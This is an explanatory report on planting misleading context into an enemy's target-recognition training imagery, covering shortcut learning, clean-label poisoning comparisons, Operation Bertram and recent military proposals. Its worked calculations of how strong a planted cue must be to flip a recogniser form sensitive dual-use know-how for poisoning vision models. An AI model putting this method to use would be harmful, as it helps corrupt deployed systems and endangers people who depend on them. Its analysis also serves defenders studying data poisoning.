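# Planting misleading context in an enemy's target-recognition training data

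## How a model comes to rely on a target's surroundings

Automatic target recognition software detects or names military objects in sensor images. These may be photographs from drones and satellites, thermal images, or images from synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which works at night and through cloud. Modern recognisers learn from examples rather than from a written description of the target. To train one to recognise tanks, engineers give it many labelled pictures of tanks and other things, then adjust it until its answers match the labels.

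An army that knows enemy cameras are overhead can exploit this dependence on examples, because it has some control over what the cameras record. For weeks or months, it can keep its real vehicles in one kind of setting and its decoys (dummies meant to draw fire or attention) in another. If the enemy trains a recogniser on those images, the software may learn the setting instead of the vehicle, and the army can then swap the settings when it matters. Armies have long deceived observers in this way, and the weakness in machine learning is well documented, but there seems to be no public record of an army doing all of this against a recogniser in service.

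### From photographs to a trained recogniser

The observer collects images, and analysts give each one a label such as "tank", "truck" or "decoy". For each image, a training program compares the model's answer with the label and slightly changes the model's internal numbers to reduce a measure of error called the loss. Today the model is usually a neural network with millions of these numbers. The model can reduce the loss by using any pattern in the pixels that separates the labels, whether or not that pattern is part of the vehicle.

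Before a model is used, engineers commonly test it by splitting the collected images at random, training on one part and holding back the rest. Testing on the held-out images can reveal that the model has merely memorised its training pictures, but not that it relies on a pattern running through the whole collection, because the held-out images contain the same pattern.

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network on a toy problem, telling drawings of stars from drawings of moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images that followed this pattern, but no better than random guessing on images that didn't, because it had learned the drawings' positions instead of their shapes. At least three rules would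 have solved the original task (shape, position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller), and no test on images from the same collection could have shown which one the network used. A convolutional network, a type common in image work, could not have taken this shortcut, but it could still learn to rely on the background.

In a military image, a contextual cue is anything other than the object itself, such as the ground, a net or the truck parked alongside. A shortcut is a cue that the model uses and that predicts the label in the training data but not elsewhere. Geirhos and colleagues describe networks that recognise cows on grass but fail on cows at the beach. They also describe a pneumonia detector that had learned to identify the hospital from marks such as a metal token on the X-ray, and based its prediction on that hospital's pneumonia rate. In radar images, Shaya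 (2026) found in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* that a network could still name most vehicles after he had masked them out.

Adding more images does not by itself remove the shortcut. If the new images come from the same places and were collected in the same way, they repeat it. Geirhos and colleagues point out that even very large datasets usually contain many shortcuts.

### Planting a pairing, and breaking it

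Most shortcuts arise by accident, but in a planted pairing the observed side deliberately creates and maintains a link between an object and a contextual cue. Four kinds of cue suit this purpose, and an invented example can illustrate each.

- Background: a brigade parks its real rocket launchers along tree lines and its dummy launchers in open fields.
- Cover: real guns sit under patterned nets, dummy guns under plain tarpaulins.
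- Formation: real tanks halt in staggered pairs, dummy tanks in a straight row.
- Companion vehicle: a fuel truck stands beside every real air-defence launcher and beside none of the dummies.

Tree lines cost the army nothing but restrict where it can put its vehicles, while nets can be used anywhere. A formation requires only discipline, but a companion vehicle takes a real truck away from other work.

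No army keeps such a rule perfectly, since a crew may forget its net or a unit may have to cross a field. Images that contradict the pairing, called conflicting images, have a disproportionate effect on training because they are the only ones on which a model that follows the cue scores worse than one that follows the vehicle. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, measured this effect on bird photographs in which most birds appear against a background typical of their class. Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of class and background where the model does worst, was 74.9% when the training set held a few conflicting images and 33.4% when it held none. The observer's archive of labelled images from before the pairing began is likely to contain many conflicting images too.

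The switch is the moment when the army breaks or reverses the pairing to exploit it. The army can show a decoy with the cue that has accompanied real equipment, so that the recogniser reports a real launcher and the enemy wastes a missile or an analyst's time on a dummy. Or it can show real equipment without its usual cue, or with the decoys' cue, hoping that the recogniser misses it. Removing the cue may be the same as using the decoys' cue. If real equipment was shown under nets and decoys without them, a bare vehicle already looks like a decoy.

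Roder and Schweighofer also tested a switch of settings with civilian vehicles. They made synthetic images of four vehicle types (sedan, minivan, SUV and pickup truck) in four settings (urban, highway, rural and off-road). In training, each type appeared in only two settings, which it shared with one other type. In the test, the two pairs of types swapped settings. A network trained in the ordinary way identified 37.9% of the vehicles correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. Its accuracy on the worst combination was 9.5%, though that figure varied widely across three training runs. When the researchers cut the vehicles out of the training images and pasted them onto mixed backgrounds, accuracy rose to 95.3%. The vehicles could therefore be told apart, but the original training had not required the network to do so. However, the images were synthetic, and the training set had no exceptions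 to the pairing of vehicles and settings, which an army in the field could not expect to achieve.

### What the cue is worth

A small calculation shows why a model would use the cue. Suppose a recogniser must decide whether a vehicle is real or a decoy, and both are equally likely beforehand. A cue's evidence ratio, or likelihood ratio, is how many times more often it appears with one class than with the other. If this vehicle's visible shape and shadow appear ten times as often with real vehicles as with decoys, the ratio is 10 to 1 for "real".

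The army has kept 95% of its real vehicles under patterned nets and 95% of its decoys under plain tarpaulins. A patterned net therefore appears over 95% of the real vehicles and 5% of the decoys, so this context has an evidence ratio of 19 to 1 for "real". If view and context are independent within each class, their ratios multiply. A real vehicle under its usual net then has odds of 190 to 1 for "real", a probability of 99.5%.

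When the army makes the switch, it puts the same vehicle under a tarpaulin. The view of the vehicle still favours "real" 10 to 1, but the tarpaulin favours "decoy" 19 to 1, so the odds on "real" fall to 10/19, a probability of about 34%, and the recogniser reports a decoy. The recogniser can also mistake a decoy for a real vehicle. If a decoy's shape favours "decoy" 10 to 1 but it is under a patterned net, the odds on "real" are 19/10, a probability of about 66%.

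The 19 is a normal result of training. *Complexity Matters* (2024), a theoretical study of how networks learn when such cues are present, derives the same quantity for an idealised model that sees only the cue. If the cue agrees with the label in a share λ of the training images, the output that minimises the usual classification loss has a size of log(λ/(1−λ)). With λ at 0.95 that is log 19, about 2.9. Evidence adds on this scale instead of multiplying, so the view contributes log 10, about 2.3, and the reversed context subtracts 2.9. The total is slightly below zero, which favours "decoy".

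It is therefore sensible for the recogniser to use the contextual cue as long as its pairing with the class holds. If every view alone points to the right class ten times in eleven, a recogniser that looks only at the vehicle is right 91% of the time. One that also uses the context will side with it whenever the two disagree, because the context favours its class by 19 to 1 and the view by only 10 to 1, and it is right 95% of the time. It would also score higher on held-out images from the same collection, so an engineer choosing by test score would choose it. If the army then reverses the pairing on every vehicle, this recogniser is wrong every time, while the one that looks only at the vehicle is still right 91% of the time.

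The damage from the switch depends on how well the sensor sees the vehicle. The table gives the probability the idealised recogniser assigns to "real" when the vehicle is real, with the same 19-to-1 context throughout.

| Evidence from the view | View alone | With the usual context | With the context reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 (blurred or half hidden) | 67% | 97% | 10% |
| 10 to 1 | 91% | 99.5% | 34% |
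| 100 to 1 | 99% | over 99.9% | 84% |
| 1,000 to 1 (sharp and close) | 99.9% | over 99.9% | 98% |

Context changes the answer only when the view of the target provides weaker evidence than the context does, which here means below 19 to 1. This is often the case in reconnaissance images, where a vehicle may cover a few dozen pixels and be partly hidden by branches, while the field around it fills the frame.

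People rely on context in the same conditions. *Context in object detection* (2025), a literature review, describes how the background and nearby objects help people infer what a partly hidden object is, and how computer vision systems use the same information to avoid errors. *Putting visual object recognition in context* (2019) found that surroundings still helped people when considerably blurred, so context can remain useful when the image is too poor to recognize the object itself. *When Pigs Fly* (2021) found that normal surroundings helped people most with small objects, and that unusual arrangements, such as an object floating in mid-air, could make recognition slightly worse than no surroundings at all.

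The evidence for models is less regular than the table. The network tested in *When Pigs Fly* gained about 4% from normal context on both small and large objects. A trained network also does not multiply exact ratios, so it may give a cue more or less weight than 19 to 1 warrants, depending on how easily it learns the cue and what else the images contain.

### How this differs from patches and backdoors

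The adversarial patch, a better-known way of fooling image recognisers, resembles the planted pairing but works on a model that has already finished training. *Adversarial Patch* (2017) describes printed images that an attacker can place in any scene to make a classifier ignore everything else in view and report a class the attacker has chosen. The attacker has to compute the pattern, which looks like nothing in nature. A patterned net is an ordinary object with no special effect on a recogniser trained on other images, and the army needs neither a copy of the enemy's model nor any computing to use it. However, the army must act before the training takes place and guess which images will go into it.

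A backdoor also starts in the training data. In the standard form, the attacker adds a small mark to some training images and changes their labels to a class of its choice. The model learns to associate the mark with that class and then misclassifies images that carry it. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces this form to a 2017 attack called BadNets. The mark can be an ordinary object. Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, searched public photo collections for objects that often appear together. In their example, the attacker relabels all images of a table with a pencil on it as "chair", which makes the pencil a trigger. This is much like the companion vehicle, except that here the attacker sets the labels.

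The enemy's analysts label the images, so an army under observation has no control over the labels. NIST calls poisoning under this condition clean-label poisoning, and notes that clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned images to work. Planting a misleading pairing of target and surroundings is closely related, but it uses real objects in front of someone else's camera. Every label can be correct, in which case an audit that looks for wrong labels will find nothing. According to *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025), only a few studies have treated backdoors as a case of spurious correlation, the statistical term for a link like the one between cows and grass.

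Because the enemy labels the images, the army's decoys must not be too good. If the analysts take some decoys for real vehicles, images of tarpaulins enter the collection labelled "real", which weakens the link between tarpaulins and decoys. Suppose the army shows equal numbers of decoys and real vehicles, and the analysts mislabel a fifth of the decoys. The tarpaulin then appears in 20% of the images labelled "real" and 95% of those labelled "decoy", and its evidence ratio drops from 19 to under 5. At that ratio, the recogniser scores the real vehicle under the tarpaulin at about 68% "real", and the switch fails. The army needs an enemy that can tell decoys from real equipment when it labels the images, perhaps from later reports or closer photographs, but then relies on a recogniser that cannot tell them apart.

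Outside such calculations, the scheme's success depends on whether recognisers learn these shortcuts when they could learn from the vehicle itself, and on how long an army must keep up the pairing before the enemy's model learns it.

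## Operation Bertram, 1942: false pairings staged for aerial observers

In Operation Bertram, in the autumn of 1942, the British Eighth Army in Egypt staged two false pairings for enemy reconnaissance and broke both around the start of a battle. The operation shows what it takes to keep up a false pairing in the field, and how hard it is to establish afterwards how much the pairing achieved. It is not evidence about software, because the observers were German and Italian airmen and intelligence officers.

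The Eighth Army faced the German and Italian Panzer Army near El Alamein, on a front with no open flank. Its commander, General Bernard Montgomery, planned to break through in the north, near the coast road, while a smaller attack in the south pinned down part of the enemy's armour. General Harold Alexander, the British commander-in-chief in the Middle East, described the deception in a despatch that the London Gazette printed in 1948 and ibiblio reproduces. He thought it impossible to hide that an attack was coming, so the plan aimed to mislead the enemy about its date and place. In the south, the army laid a dummy pipeline of old petrol tins at a pace that suggested it would be finished on 5 November, but the real attack began on 23 October.

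### Tanks under lorry covers

The staff worked out how the northern sector would look from the air just before the battle, then made it look that way early. By 1 October they had parked transport where the attacking troops would be on 23 October. NZETC's *The Development of the Plans*, a chapter of the New Zealand official history, describes the aim as a constant density of vehicles, so that airmen would see none of the build-up that normally precedes an offensive. Ordinary supply traffic moved openly by day, and convoys brought up real equipment at night to replace dummies.

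The tanks were harder to hide, because the armoured divisions of 10 Corps, which were to pass through the gap that the infantry made, were training well behind the front and had to reach two assembly areas near the coast unnoticed. History of War's *Operation Bertram* gives the code name Martello for the assembly area at El Imayid. According to Alexander, the army had filled the two areas by about 6 October with roughly 2,000 vehicles each, and with over 700 dummy vehicles that would later go over the tanks. These covers, called Sunshields, were canvas on a lorry-shaped frame large enough to hold a tank. The army already had the idea, since an earlier British despatch in The Gazette lists improved lorry hoods for tanks among the army's recent developments.

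Weapons and Warfare, an unsigned online account and so a weaker source, explains the reasoning behind the lorry park. The Germans were bound to notice it, but they would come to ignore it because nothing appeared to happen there.

On 19 October, 10 Corps drove to staging areas in the open, as if on a training move. According to the online account, the next move began on the night of 20–21 October, after the lorry park had been on show for about two weeks. The tanks travelled only in the dark. Each crew had already visited its parking place and practised with the cover, and had the cover up before first light. Behind them, soldiers wiped out the tracks and put a dummy tank where each real one had stood.

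Tanks took on the shape and place of lorries, while dummies took the place of the tanks. If the vehicles already in the assembly areas stayed there, about one lorry shape in six now had a tank under it. An airman who kept reporting every shape as a lorry would have been right about five times in six but would have missed every tank among them.

German records support the claim that nobody noticed. According to the New Zealand history, Axis air reconnaissance reported daily that the British positions and the density of troops in them had not changed significantly. The Panzer Army's intelligence officers knew there were dummy vehicles behind the British lines, where the army had put up about 4,000. But they assumed these were meant to draw bombers away from the main airfields, because both sides had long placed dummies around little-used landing grounds for that purpose. Gales on 16 and 17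 October tore many of the dummies apart, and the camouflage units repaired them quickly under extra fighter cover.

General Wilhelm von Thoma, whom the British captured during the battle, told Montgomery he had expected the attack in the south and had believed the British had at least one more armoured division than they did. Alexander wrote that on 24 October the enemy still thought most of the British armour was in the south, and that the enemy did not concentrate everything against the real attack until the 26th.

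The contribution of the two weeks of parked lorries is less certain. A good cover might have fooled an airman who had never seen the park before. According to the New Zealand history, dummies were hard to tell from real vehicles even from a short way off on the ground. Alexander also credits the air forces with preventing the enemy from observing British positions, so there may be few photographs in which anyone could have spotted the switch. The lorry park was only one of several influences on the German command. The British sent bogus radio traffic, simulated a landing on the coast and made a real attack in the south, and the Axis commander, General Georg Stumme, died of a heart attack on the first night.

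### The neglected guns at Munassib

According to Weapons and Warfare, British camouflage units set up dummy field guns at Munassib, in the southern sector, on 15 October and hid them as carefully as a real battery. After a few days they let the camouflage deteriorate, apparently so that the Germans would realise the guns were fakes. Shortly after the battle began, the British replaced the dummies with real guns, which surprised a column of German armour that came to probe the supposed decoy.

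The contextual cue was neglected camouflage, which the deception paired with dummy guns. The dummies stood there for a little over a week, and the neglect was visible for only part of that time. An observer who marked the position as a dummy battery was correct until the night real guns replaced the dummies. The real guns then stood in the place, and presumably in the condition, that the enemy associated with decoys.

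This account has weaker support than the one of the lorry park. Alexander's despatch confirms that dummy guns represented the planned artillery concentrations in the south and that real guns later replaced them, but he does not mention deliberate neglect. That detail comes from the online account, which quotes no German report. The enemy's belief that the guns were fakes is therefore an inference from the column's behaviour, and a tank commander might have probed the position without deciding whether the guns were real. The National Archives' *Western Desert deception, dummy Tomahawk aircraft* (1942) describes the Eighth Army's notes on the plan, which include 51 photographs and might show what the camouflage units intended.

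### Conditioning and Magruder's principle

Deception planners call the method used at Martello "conditioning", popularly known as crying wolf. Observers see something harmless so often that they stop reacting to it, and the dangerous thing then arrives looking the same. Conditioning works only if the sight is repeated and nothing follows from it. If tanks had driven out of the park at Martello even once, the Germans would have had a reason to watch it.

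Unlike conditioning, which creates an expectation, Magruder's principle uses one the enemy already has, on the grounds that it is easier to maintain a belief than to change it. *The Challenge of Applying Tactical Deception when Conducting Large Scale Combat Operations* (Martinez, 2021) traces the name to the Confederate general John Magruder. In Virginia in April 1862, Magruder had about 13,000 men against a far larger Union army under George McClellan. He spread out his troops, staged false patrols and set up logs as cannon, convincing McClellan that he faced 100,000 men. This fitted what McClellan already expected and delayed him for several weeks.

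The US Army has taught the principle for decades. FM 90-2, an older manual that the Federation of American Scientists keeps online, reports that 110 of 131 historical deceptions (84%) relied on something the enemy already believed. The manual treats this as a sign that past planners believed in the principle. That is a fair reading, but the figure alone does not show that such deceptions worked better than the other 21.

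Bertram exploited what the Germans already believed in both sectors. According to the New Zealand history, troops, vehicles and supply dumps already crowded the coastal strip by September, so a large lorry park there was unremarkable. The Germans also knew that the British used dummies, so they could easily accept that a badly kept battery was a dummy. They thought the dummies they had noticed were there to attract bombs, so they had no need to look for another explanation.

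*Deception on the Transparent Battlefield* (2025), an article by Posey and Metcalf in Small Wars Journal, describes a similar case from the 1991 Gulf War. Coalition planners used a method called See-Think-Do, working backwards. They first decided what Saddam Hussein should do (keep his Republican Guard facing the coast of Kuwait), then what he would have to think, and finally what his observers would have to see. Iraqi observers spotted fuel convoys, bridging equipment and new tent complexes that pointed to an attack from the west, but decision-makers dismissed these as routine rotations or exercises because they already expected a frontal attack from the south.

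### What carries over to a trained model

Deceiving a recogniser would take much of the same physical work. An army would still have to decide in advance which picture it wants the enemy to collect, stage it early and keep it consistent. That takes labour, materials and discipline, and Alexander thought that carelessness in any one area might have revealed the whole plan. A single lapse is less likely to do so when the target is a model, because it adds only one conflicting image among many. But even a few such images can matter, as they did in Roder and Schweighofer's bird experiment.

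The labels could also be correct when they were made, as they were in the desert. Anyone who labelled photographs of Martello before 20 October as showing lorries would have been right, as would anyone who labelled the guns at Munassib as dummies. In both places the army waited until the enemy had good reason for its labels, and then changed what was there.

Human observers, however, expect a story, and much of Bertram went into supplying one. An officer who followed the pipeline's progress could work out a date for the attack. A recogniser that names vehicles in single images does not use false radio traffic or a pipeline outside the frame, and it does not estimate when the attack will come. To influence the enemy's estimate of the date, the army still has to deceive the people who read the recogniser's output.

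The Germans could mark a depression on a map as a dummy battery and remember this the next day. A recogniser that judges each picture separately has no such record, although it may learn the look of the ground if many of its training images come from there. An army that wants to mislead a recogniser over a wide area would therefore do better with a cue that travels with the equipment, such as a net or a companion vehicle, than with one tied to a single site.

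People can also grow suspicious, sometimes from a single sign. They may wonder why a battery never fires, and send a low-flying aircraft or a patrol to look. On the afternoon of 23 October, British troops in the south made some of their preparations before dusk. NZETC's *13 Corps' Operations*, another chapter of the New Zealand history, reports that the German armoured division in that sector later hinted that the attack had not been altogether unexpected. A recogniser does not evaluate why a vehicle is where it is, and it can get a closer photograph only if engineers build that ability into the system around it.

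However, people are good at explaining away what doesn't fit, as the Iraqi command did when it discounted evidence that contradicted its expectations. Training gives conflicting images extra weight, which makes a model harder to deceive in this respect. The confirmation bias that Magruder's principle exploits has no direct counterpart in training, and the closest equivalent is the observer's archive of older images. If that archive already shows most real launchers beside trees and most decoys in the open, an army that continues the pattern has less to do than one that starts a pattern the archive contradicts.

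The biggest difference is when learning happens. German airmen got used to the lorry park as they watched it, so each day of the display could affect their judgement immediately. An ordinary recogniser changes only when engineers retrain it, so two weeks of staging has no effect on the model unless they include the new images in training. If they do, and the model learns the shortcut, it will keep making the same mistake after the switch until someone retrains it again. At Munassib, the first shots from the real guns would have revealed the trick to everyone who saw them. A recogniser would be just as wrong about the next battery, so the army could repeat the trick until analysts noticed the errors and stopped trusting the output.

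The two weeks at Martello are a poor guide to how long an army would need to mislead a model, because that depends on how many of its staged images reach the next training set and how many older images they must outweigh. This is a reason to start well before a war, as some have recently proposed.

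## Proposals to shape a rival's training imagery in peacetime

Lieutenant Colonel Stephan Pikner of the US Army made the most direct proposal, in a 2021 Military Review article, which Diálogo Américas (2021) republished. He wanted American units to use peacetime deployments and exercises to influence the data that rivals collect on them to train AI targeting systems. Other American and Chinese writers have suggested related ideas, but most involve fake signals or tampered files rather than staged scenes.

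### Pikner's plan for 2035

Rival powers protect the approaches to a region with concealed sensors and long-range missiles, which are slow and dangerous to search for. Pikner proposed making an enemy reveal them by tempting it to fire at units that do not exist. He expected that by 2035 a rival would use machine learning to combine images, heat, radio emissions, social media posts and supply contracts into suggested targets for its officers. He thought creating false targets was more promising than concealing real ones, because a unit could hardly hide from all these sources at once.

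Pikner argued that deception could disrupt the training of a target-recognition system by obscuring what a real target looks like, so that the system would search the wrong places for the wrong signs. Rivals are already collecting training examples in peacetime, so this work has to begin before any crisis. Teams would follow units through exercises and foreign deployments and record everything a rival's sensors could detect. In a crisis, real units could then suppress those signs while decoy units reproduced them.

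Armies try to train as they would fight, but Pikner wanted them to save many of their masking measures for a real crisis. If a unit often cuts its radio emissions on deployment, the rival will look harder for other signs of it, which the unit may be unable to hide in a war.

Rehearsing radio silence in peacetime can make it less effective at hiding a unit later, as an invented example shows. Suppose a rival detects radio signals in 95% of its observations of a battalion and in 5% of its observations of places without one. If the battalion then goes silent, the silence favours "no battalion" by 19 to 1. But if the battalion has practised silence half the time in peacetime, silence appears in 50% of the rival's examples of the battalion and 95% of the others, so it favours "no battalion" by only 1.9 to 1. If other evidence favours "battalion" by 10 to 1, an idealised recogniser puts the probability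 that the battalion is present at 34% without the rehearsals and 84% with them.

Pikner's rule on masking is milder than a planted pairing because the army adds nothing false in peacetime. It lets the rival learn a true association between units and their emissions, then breaks it at a time of its choosing. Pikner gave no example of a background, a net or a companion vehicle, and did not estimate how many observations the rival would need. His warning still applies to those cues, so an army that wants a rival to associate its launchers with tree lines should not rehearse parking them in the open where satellites can see them.

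### Hull colour, spoiled examples and tampered files

A May 2022 article in Proceedings, the U.S. Naval Institute's magazine, raises the possibility of deceiving recognition software with paint. A model could learn that destroyers and aircraft carriers have grey hulls while container ships are black, blue or green, and a navy could then pass off a destroyer as a container ship by repainting it. Hull colour is part of the ship rather than its context, but a model can use it as a shortcut in the same way. The article reports no test of the idea.

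Rivals already train recognisers on images of American ships at sea and in port, according to the Naval Institute article, which recommends starting now with paint and removable structures that change a ship's outline. This advice conflicts with Pikner's. If the US Navy repaints its destroyers in peacetime, the rival's next training set will contain destroyers in several colours, and the model will be less likely to rely on grey. To exploit that reliance, the Navy would have to keep its ships grey until the day it needed the disguise. The article recommends such restraint for sound, suggesting that submarines emit misleading noises only when necessary, for example near hostile sensors.

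In *Military Deception*, an article for War on the Rocks, RAND researchers Geist and Blumenthal (2019) argue that the side hiding its forces has an advantage because it can study them completely, while the side searching for them has only noisy, incomplete and perhaps deliberately false data. They imagine "fog of war machines", automated planners that work out how to arrange decoys, false radio traffic and real equipment so that the resulting sensor data make no sense to people or software. They also expect armies to limit a rival's chances of collecting genuine examples, for instance by adding artificial flaws to their real signals.

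That last idea is close to a planted pairing because it attaches a false feature to the real thing, but the aim is different. Geist and Blumenthal mostly describe deception that increases ambiguity, leaving the observer unsure what it is looking at. A planted pairing has to make the observer confident that the recogniser works and then, after the switch, confident in a wrong answer.

In *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (Lieber Institute, 2025), Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, argues for covertly poisoning a rival's training data. He proposes that American agencies reach the data directly, by hacking or through people with access to a laboratory, contractor or data repository. He considers a compromised engineer the surest but riskiest method. Small distortions added over a long period, or a backdoor that works only under certain conditions, would be harder to detect.

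None of this requires staging anything in front of a camera, although Conti adds that manipulated data would work better alongside camouflage and decoys. He writes that planners should expect only to make misidentification statistically more likely, not to ensure it, a limit that fits the planted pairing.

Similar proposals exist for data other than images. The Defense News opinion piece *US must develop measures to counter Chinese artificial intelligence* (2025) suggests giving new weapons ambiguous names so that Chinese language models return irrelevant results. Chang Chih-wei, writing in Taiwan's navy journal, recommends data pollution and tactical decoys against the software China uses for wargaming.

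### Chinese writing on counter-data operations

Singer and Graham (*To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive*, Defense One, 2025) report that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) treats an enemy's AI as a target with three parts: data, algorithms and computing power. Counter-data operations include feeding in junk, slipping corrupted examples into the enemy's data and changing how a vehicle looks to cameras, radar and heat sensors. Coatings and emitters can imitate another type of vehicle, including its engine vibration. A Western study, the Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, divides AI into the same three parts.

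Singer and Graham take the scheme from a May 2025 article in PLA Daily, the Chinese military's newspaper. The article is probably "Focusing on Counter-AI Operations in Intelligentized Warfare" by Kang Ruizhi and Li Shengjie, which Morris, Gao and Wei (2025) summarise in *PLA Watch #5* as a call to prepare for enemies, such as the United States, that will rely heavily on AI.

A commentary in PLA Daily (2020) already described algorithms built on big data as fragile when the data are poisoned. In the same newspaper, Xu Zhengzhong and Shi Wenli (2021) wrote about "data risks" in operational planning. They predicted that deception through data would be used in both peace and war, and would spread from deceiving people to deceiving machines.

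Most of their article is a warning to Chinese commanders, illustrated with two historical cases. Before the Normandy landings, they write, the Allies flew two reconnaissance aircraft to the Calais area for every one they sent to Normandy, and kept the same ratio for targets bombed and tonnes of bombs dropped. An analyst who counted the flights accurately would have found 2 to 1 evidence for Calais. In ancient China, the general Sun Bin had his retreating army build 100,000 cooking stoves on one day, 50,000 on the next and 30,000 on the third. His opponent Pang Juan concluded that more than half the army had deserted, and pursued it into an ambush.

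In both cases the deceiver controlled a quantity that the observer was known to count. Xu and Shi advise commanders to collect older records, from a wider area and in more detail, which also protects well against a planted pairing. They recommend offensive use only at the end, where they tell officers to become good at making and using bad data to hide their own plans and disrupt the enemy's decisions. They do not describe an army arranging its vehicles so that a rival's recogniser learns the wrong feature.

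### What anyone has tried

Singer and Graham describe an exercise at Zhurihe, a training ground in the Gobi Desert, in which the Red force set out decoy guns and simulated the signatures of units that were not there. The Blue force's sensors and AI-assisted targeting classified these as real targets, and Blue fired on them, revealing its own positions. By the time the umpires stopped the exercise, Red had destroyed more than half of Blue's firing units. This is very close to what Pikner hoped for, but the account rests on the Red commander's explanation afterwards, and an exercise is a favourable setting for a commander's own deception.

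However, Red deceived a system that was already trained. The same is true of an August 2023 drill in which a Chinese air force drone regiment mixed real and fake targets so its pilots could practise telling them apart. Neither exercise involved an opponent's training data.

| Idea | Proposed by | Exercised | Shown to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiving a trained system with decoys and false signatures | Pikner; Chinese military writers | Yes, at Zhurihe | In the exercise, by Red's own account |
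| Controlling what a rival's sensors record in peacetime, so that its models learn the wrong signs | Pikner; in part Geist and Blumenthal | No known case | Only in the laboratory, where models do learn such cues |
| Tampering with a rival's data from inside | Conti; Chinese military writers | No known case | Only in the laboratory, as backdoors |

There appears to be no documented case of a military staging scenes for a rival's cameras to alter its training data. None of the writers above cites one, though an example would have strengthened their case. The lack of a public record is weaker evidence of absence here than it would be for a new missile, because parking launchers in a particular way for this purpose would look routine, and the army doing it would have good reason to keep it secret.

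### Practical objections

Geist and Blumenthal note that commanders have often refused to divert effort from directly fighting the enemy to deception, and that a deception the enemy sees through is worse than useless. Peacetime staging takes even more effort, because an army can't know which of many satellites, drones and phones will supply the rival's training images. It would have to pair its equipment with the misleading context on almost every occasion, through changes of unit and commander.

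The expense depends on the cue. Pikner's masking rule costs little, since units mostly go on behaving as they already do. Dummies cost more because the army has to buy and move them, though Chinese companies sell suitable props, including full-size inflatable radar vehicles with moving parts. The army can tolerate some lapses, since the calculation in the first section includes one vehicle in twenty breaking the rule. Pikner would give the campaign to a field army headquarters that concentrates on one rival, so that somebody maintains it for years.

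Planners would also have neither the rival's model nor its outputs, according to the Naval Institute article, so they would have to practise on their own best guess at the model. This is a serious handicap for a patch or a paint scheme, but less so for a planted pairing, which does not target a particular model.

The army would find it harder to work around its ignorance of the rest of the rival's process. The rival's engineers may crop each image tightly around the vehicle, which would remove most of the background, or add so many commercial photographs that the pairing has little effect. The army could test its plan by training its own recognisers on overhead pictures of its exercises, which Pikner's monitoring teams would be well placed to collect. That would show whether a typical model learns the cue, but not whether the rival's model had learned it. Trying a decoy on the rival beforehand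 would give the rival images that contradict the pairing. Geist and Blumenthal quote the strategist Paul Bracken on how hard it is to prove that a deception will work.

Another objection is that crews who never practise a masking measure may do it badly in war. Tank crews rehearsed with their covers before Operation Bertram. Pikner reserved "many" measures for a crisis, not all of them, so an army could still practise indoors, in simulators or with a few vehicles at a time. Practising at night hides less than it did in 1942, because radar satellites can produce images in the dark. This compromise would leave some units less skilled, and nobody can measure in advance whether the deception's benefit would justify that.

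The army could also mislead its own software. If it trains recognisers to identify friendly vehicles, its own exercises are an obvious source of pictures, and those pictures now contain the pairing. After the switch, its drones might fail to recognise its own launchers. Conti warns that images poisoned by an enemy could cause target recognition systems to misidentify friendly forces, but a planted pairing could have this effect without any enemy involvement. To prevent this, the army would need to keep a separate set of images taken in varied settings and make sure that everyone who trains a friendly model uses it.

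Allies complicate this. Pikner expected any future land war to involve a coalition and wanted to record and imitate allied units too. An ally that operates the same launcher but parks it anywhere will produce many conflicting images. Telling the ally about the scheme means more people could leak it, but otherwise the ally's own recognisers are exposed to the same false cue. Restricting the pairing to equipment that only one country operates avoids most of these problems. Pikner also noted that ports and transport hubs often serve civilians and stand near cities, so host governments may limit what a visiting army can stage there.

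Geist and Blumenthal worry that widespread deception would harm relations between states. Once each side assumes the other is staging what it shows, sincere attempts at openness lose their value, and both sides spend more on vigilance. Conti expects retaliation in kind. A rival that discovered a planted pairing could plant one of its own, or quietly retrain its model and let the army that planted the pairing go on believing the deception still worked.

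### Ruses, perfidy and the choice of cue

The law of armed conflict allows most of what this report has described so far. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) permits ruses of war, which mislead an enemy without breaking any other rule. Article 37 lists camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation as examples. The protocol forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy, which means inviting him to believe that the law entitles him to protection or obliges him to give it, while intending to betray that belief. China and Russia are parties to the protocol. The United States has signed but not ratified it, but is bound by the older Hague Regulations, which forbid killing or wounding treacherously.

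Whether the deception is lawful or perfidious depends on why the enemy holds fire. If a recogniser classifies a real launcher as a dummy because it stands under the decoys' usual tarpaulin, the enemy holds fire to save a missile. The army has betrayed no legal trust, because no law protects a dummy. Bertram's lorry-shaped covers were similarly lawful because an army lorry is itself a legitimate target. If the launcher is instead disguised as a school bus and fires from that disguise, the enemy has held fire because the law requires him to spare civilians. The attack is perfidy if it kills, injures or captures someone as a result.

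A civilian vehicle parked beside the target falls between these cases. Suppose an army always parks a civilian delivery van beside its dummy launchers and never beside the real ones, then reverses the arrangement. The van does not present the launcher as civilian, so this is probably still a ruse. But other rules apply if the van has people in it or the site is on a busy street. The protocol forbids using civilians to shield military objectives (Article 51) and requires each side, as far as feasible, to keep military objectives away from densely populated areas (Article 58).

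The rules on protected sites are stricter still. An army may not use a hospital to shield a launcher, so it could not teach a rival's model that launchers next to hospitals are decoys and then move real launchers there. Pikner himself asked for clear limits around hospitals, religious sites and medical staff, and wanted the army to agree on them with its allies.

Emblems are the simplest case. Article 38 prohibits improper use of the red cross, the red crescent and similar signs even if no one is harmed, so there is no need to prove perfidy. The First Geneva Convention of 1949, to which the United States is a party, also restricts the red cross emblem in peacetime, when most of the planting would happen and the rules on perfidy and shielding do not yet apply. An army would break the law if it parked a vehicle marked with a red cross beside its dummies during peacetime exercises.

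Custom has long allowed a warship to disguise itself as a merchant vessel, provided it shows its true flag before attacking, and the protocol does not change the existing rules on flags at sea. A destroyer disguised as a container ship could therefore lawfully evade a recogniser, but it could not open fire while posing as a civilian ship.

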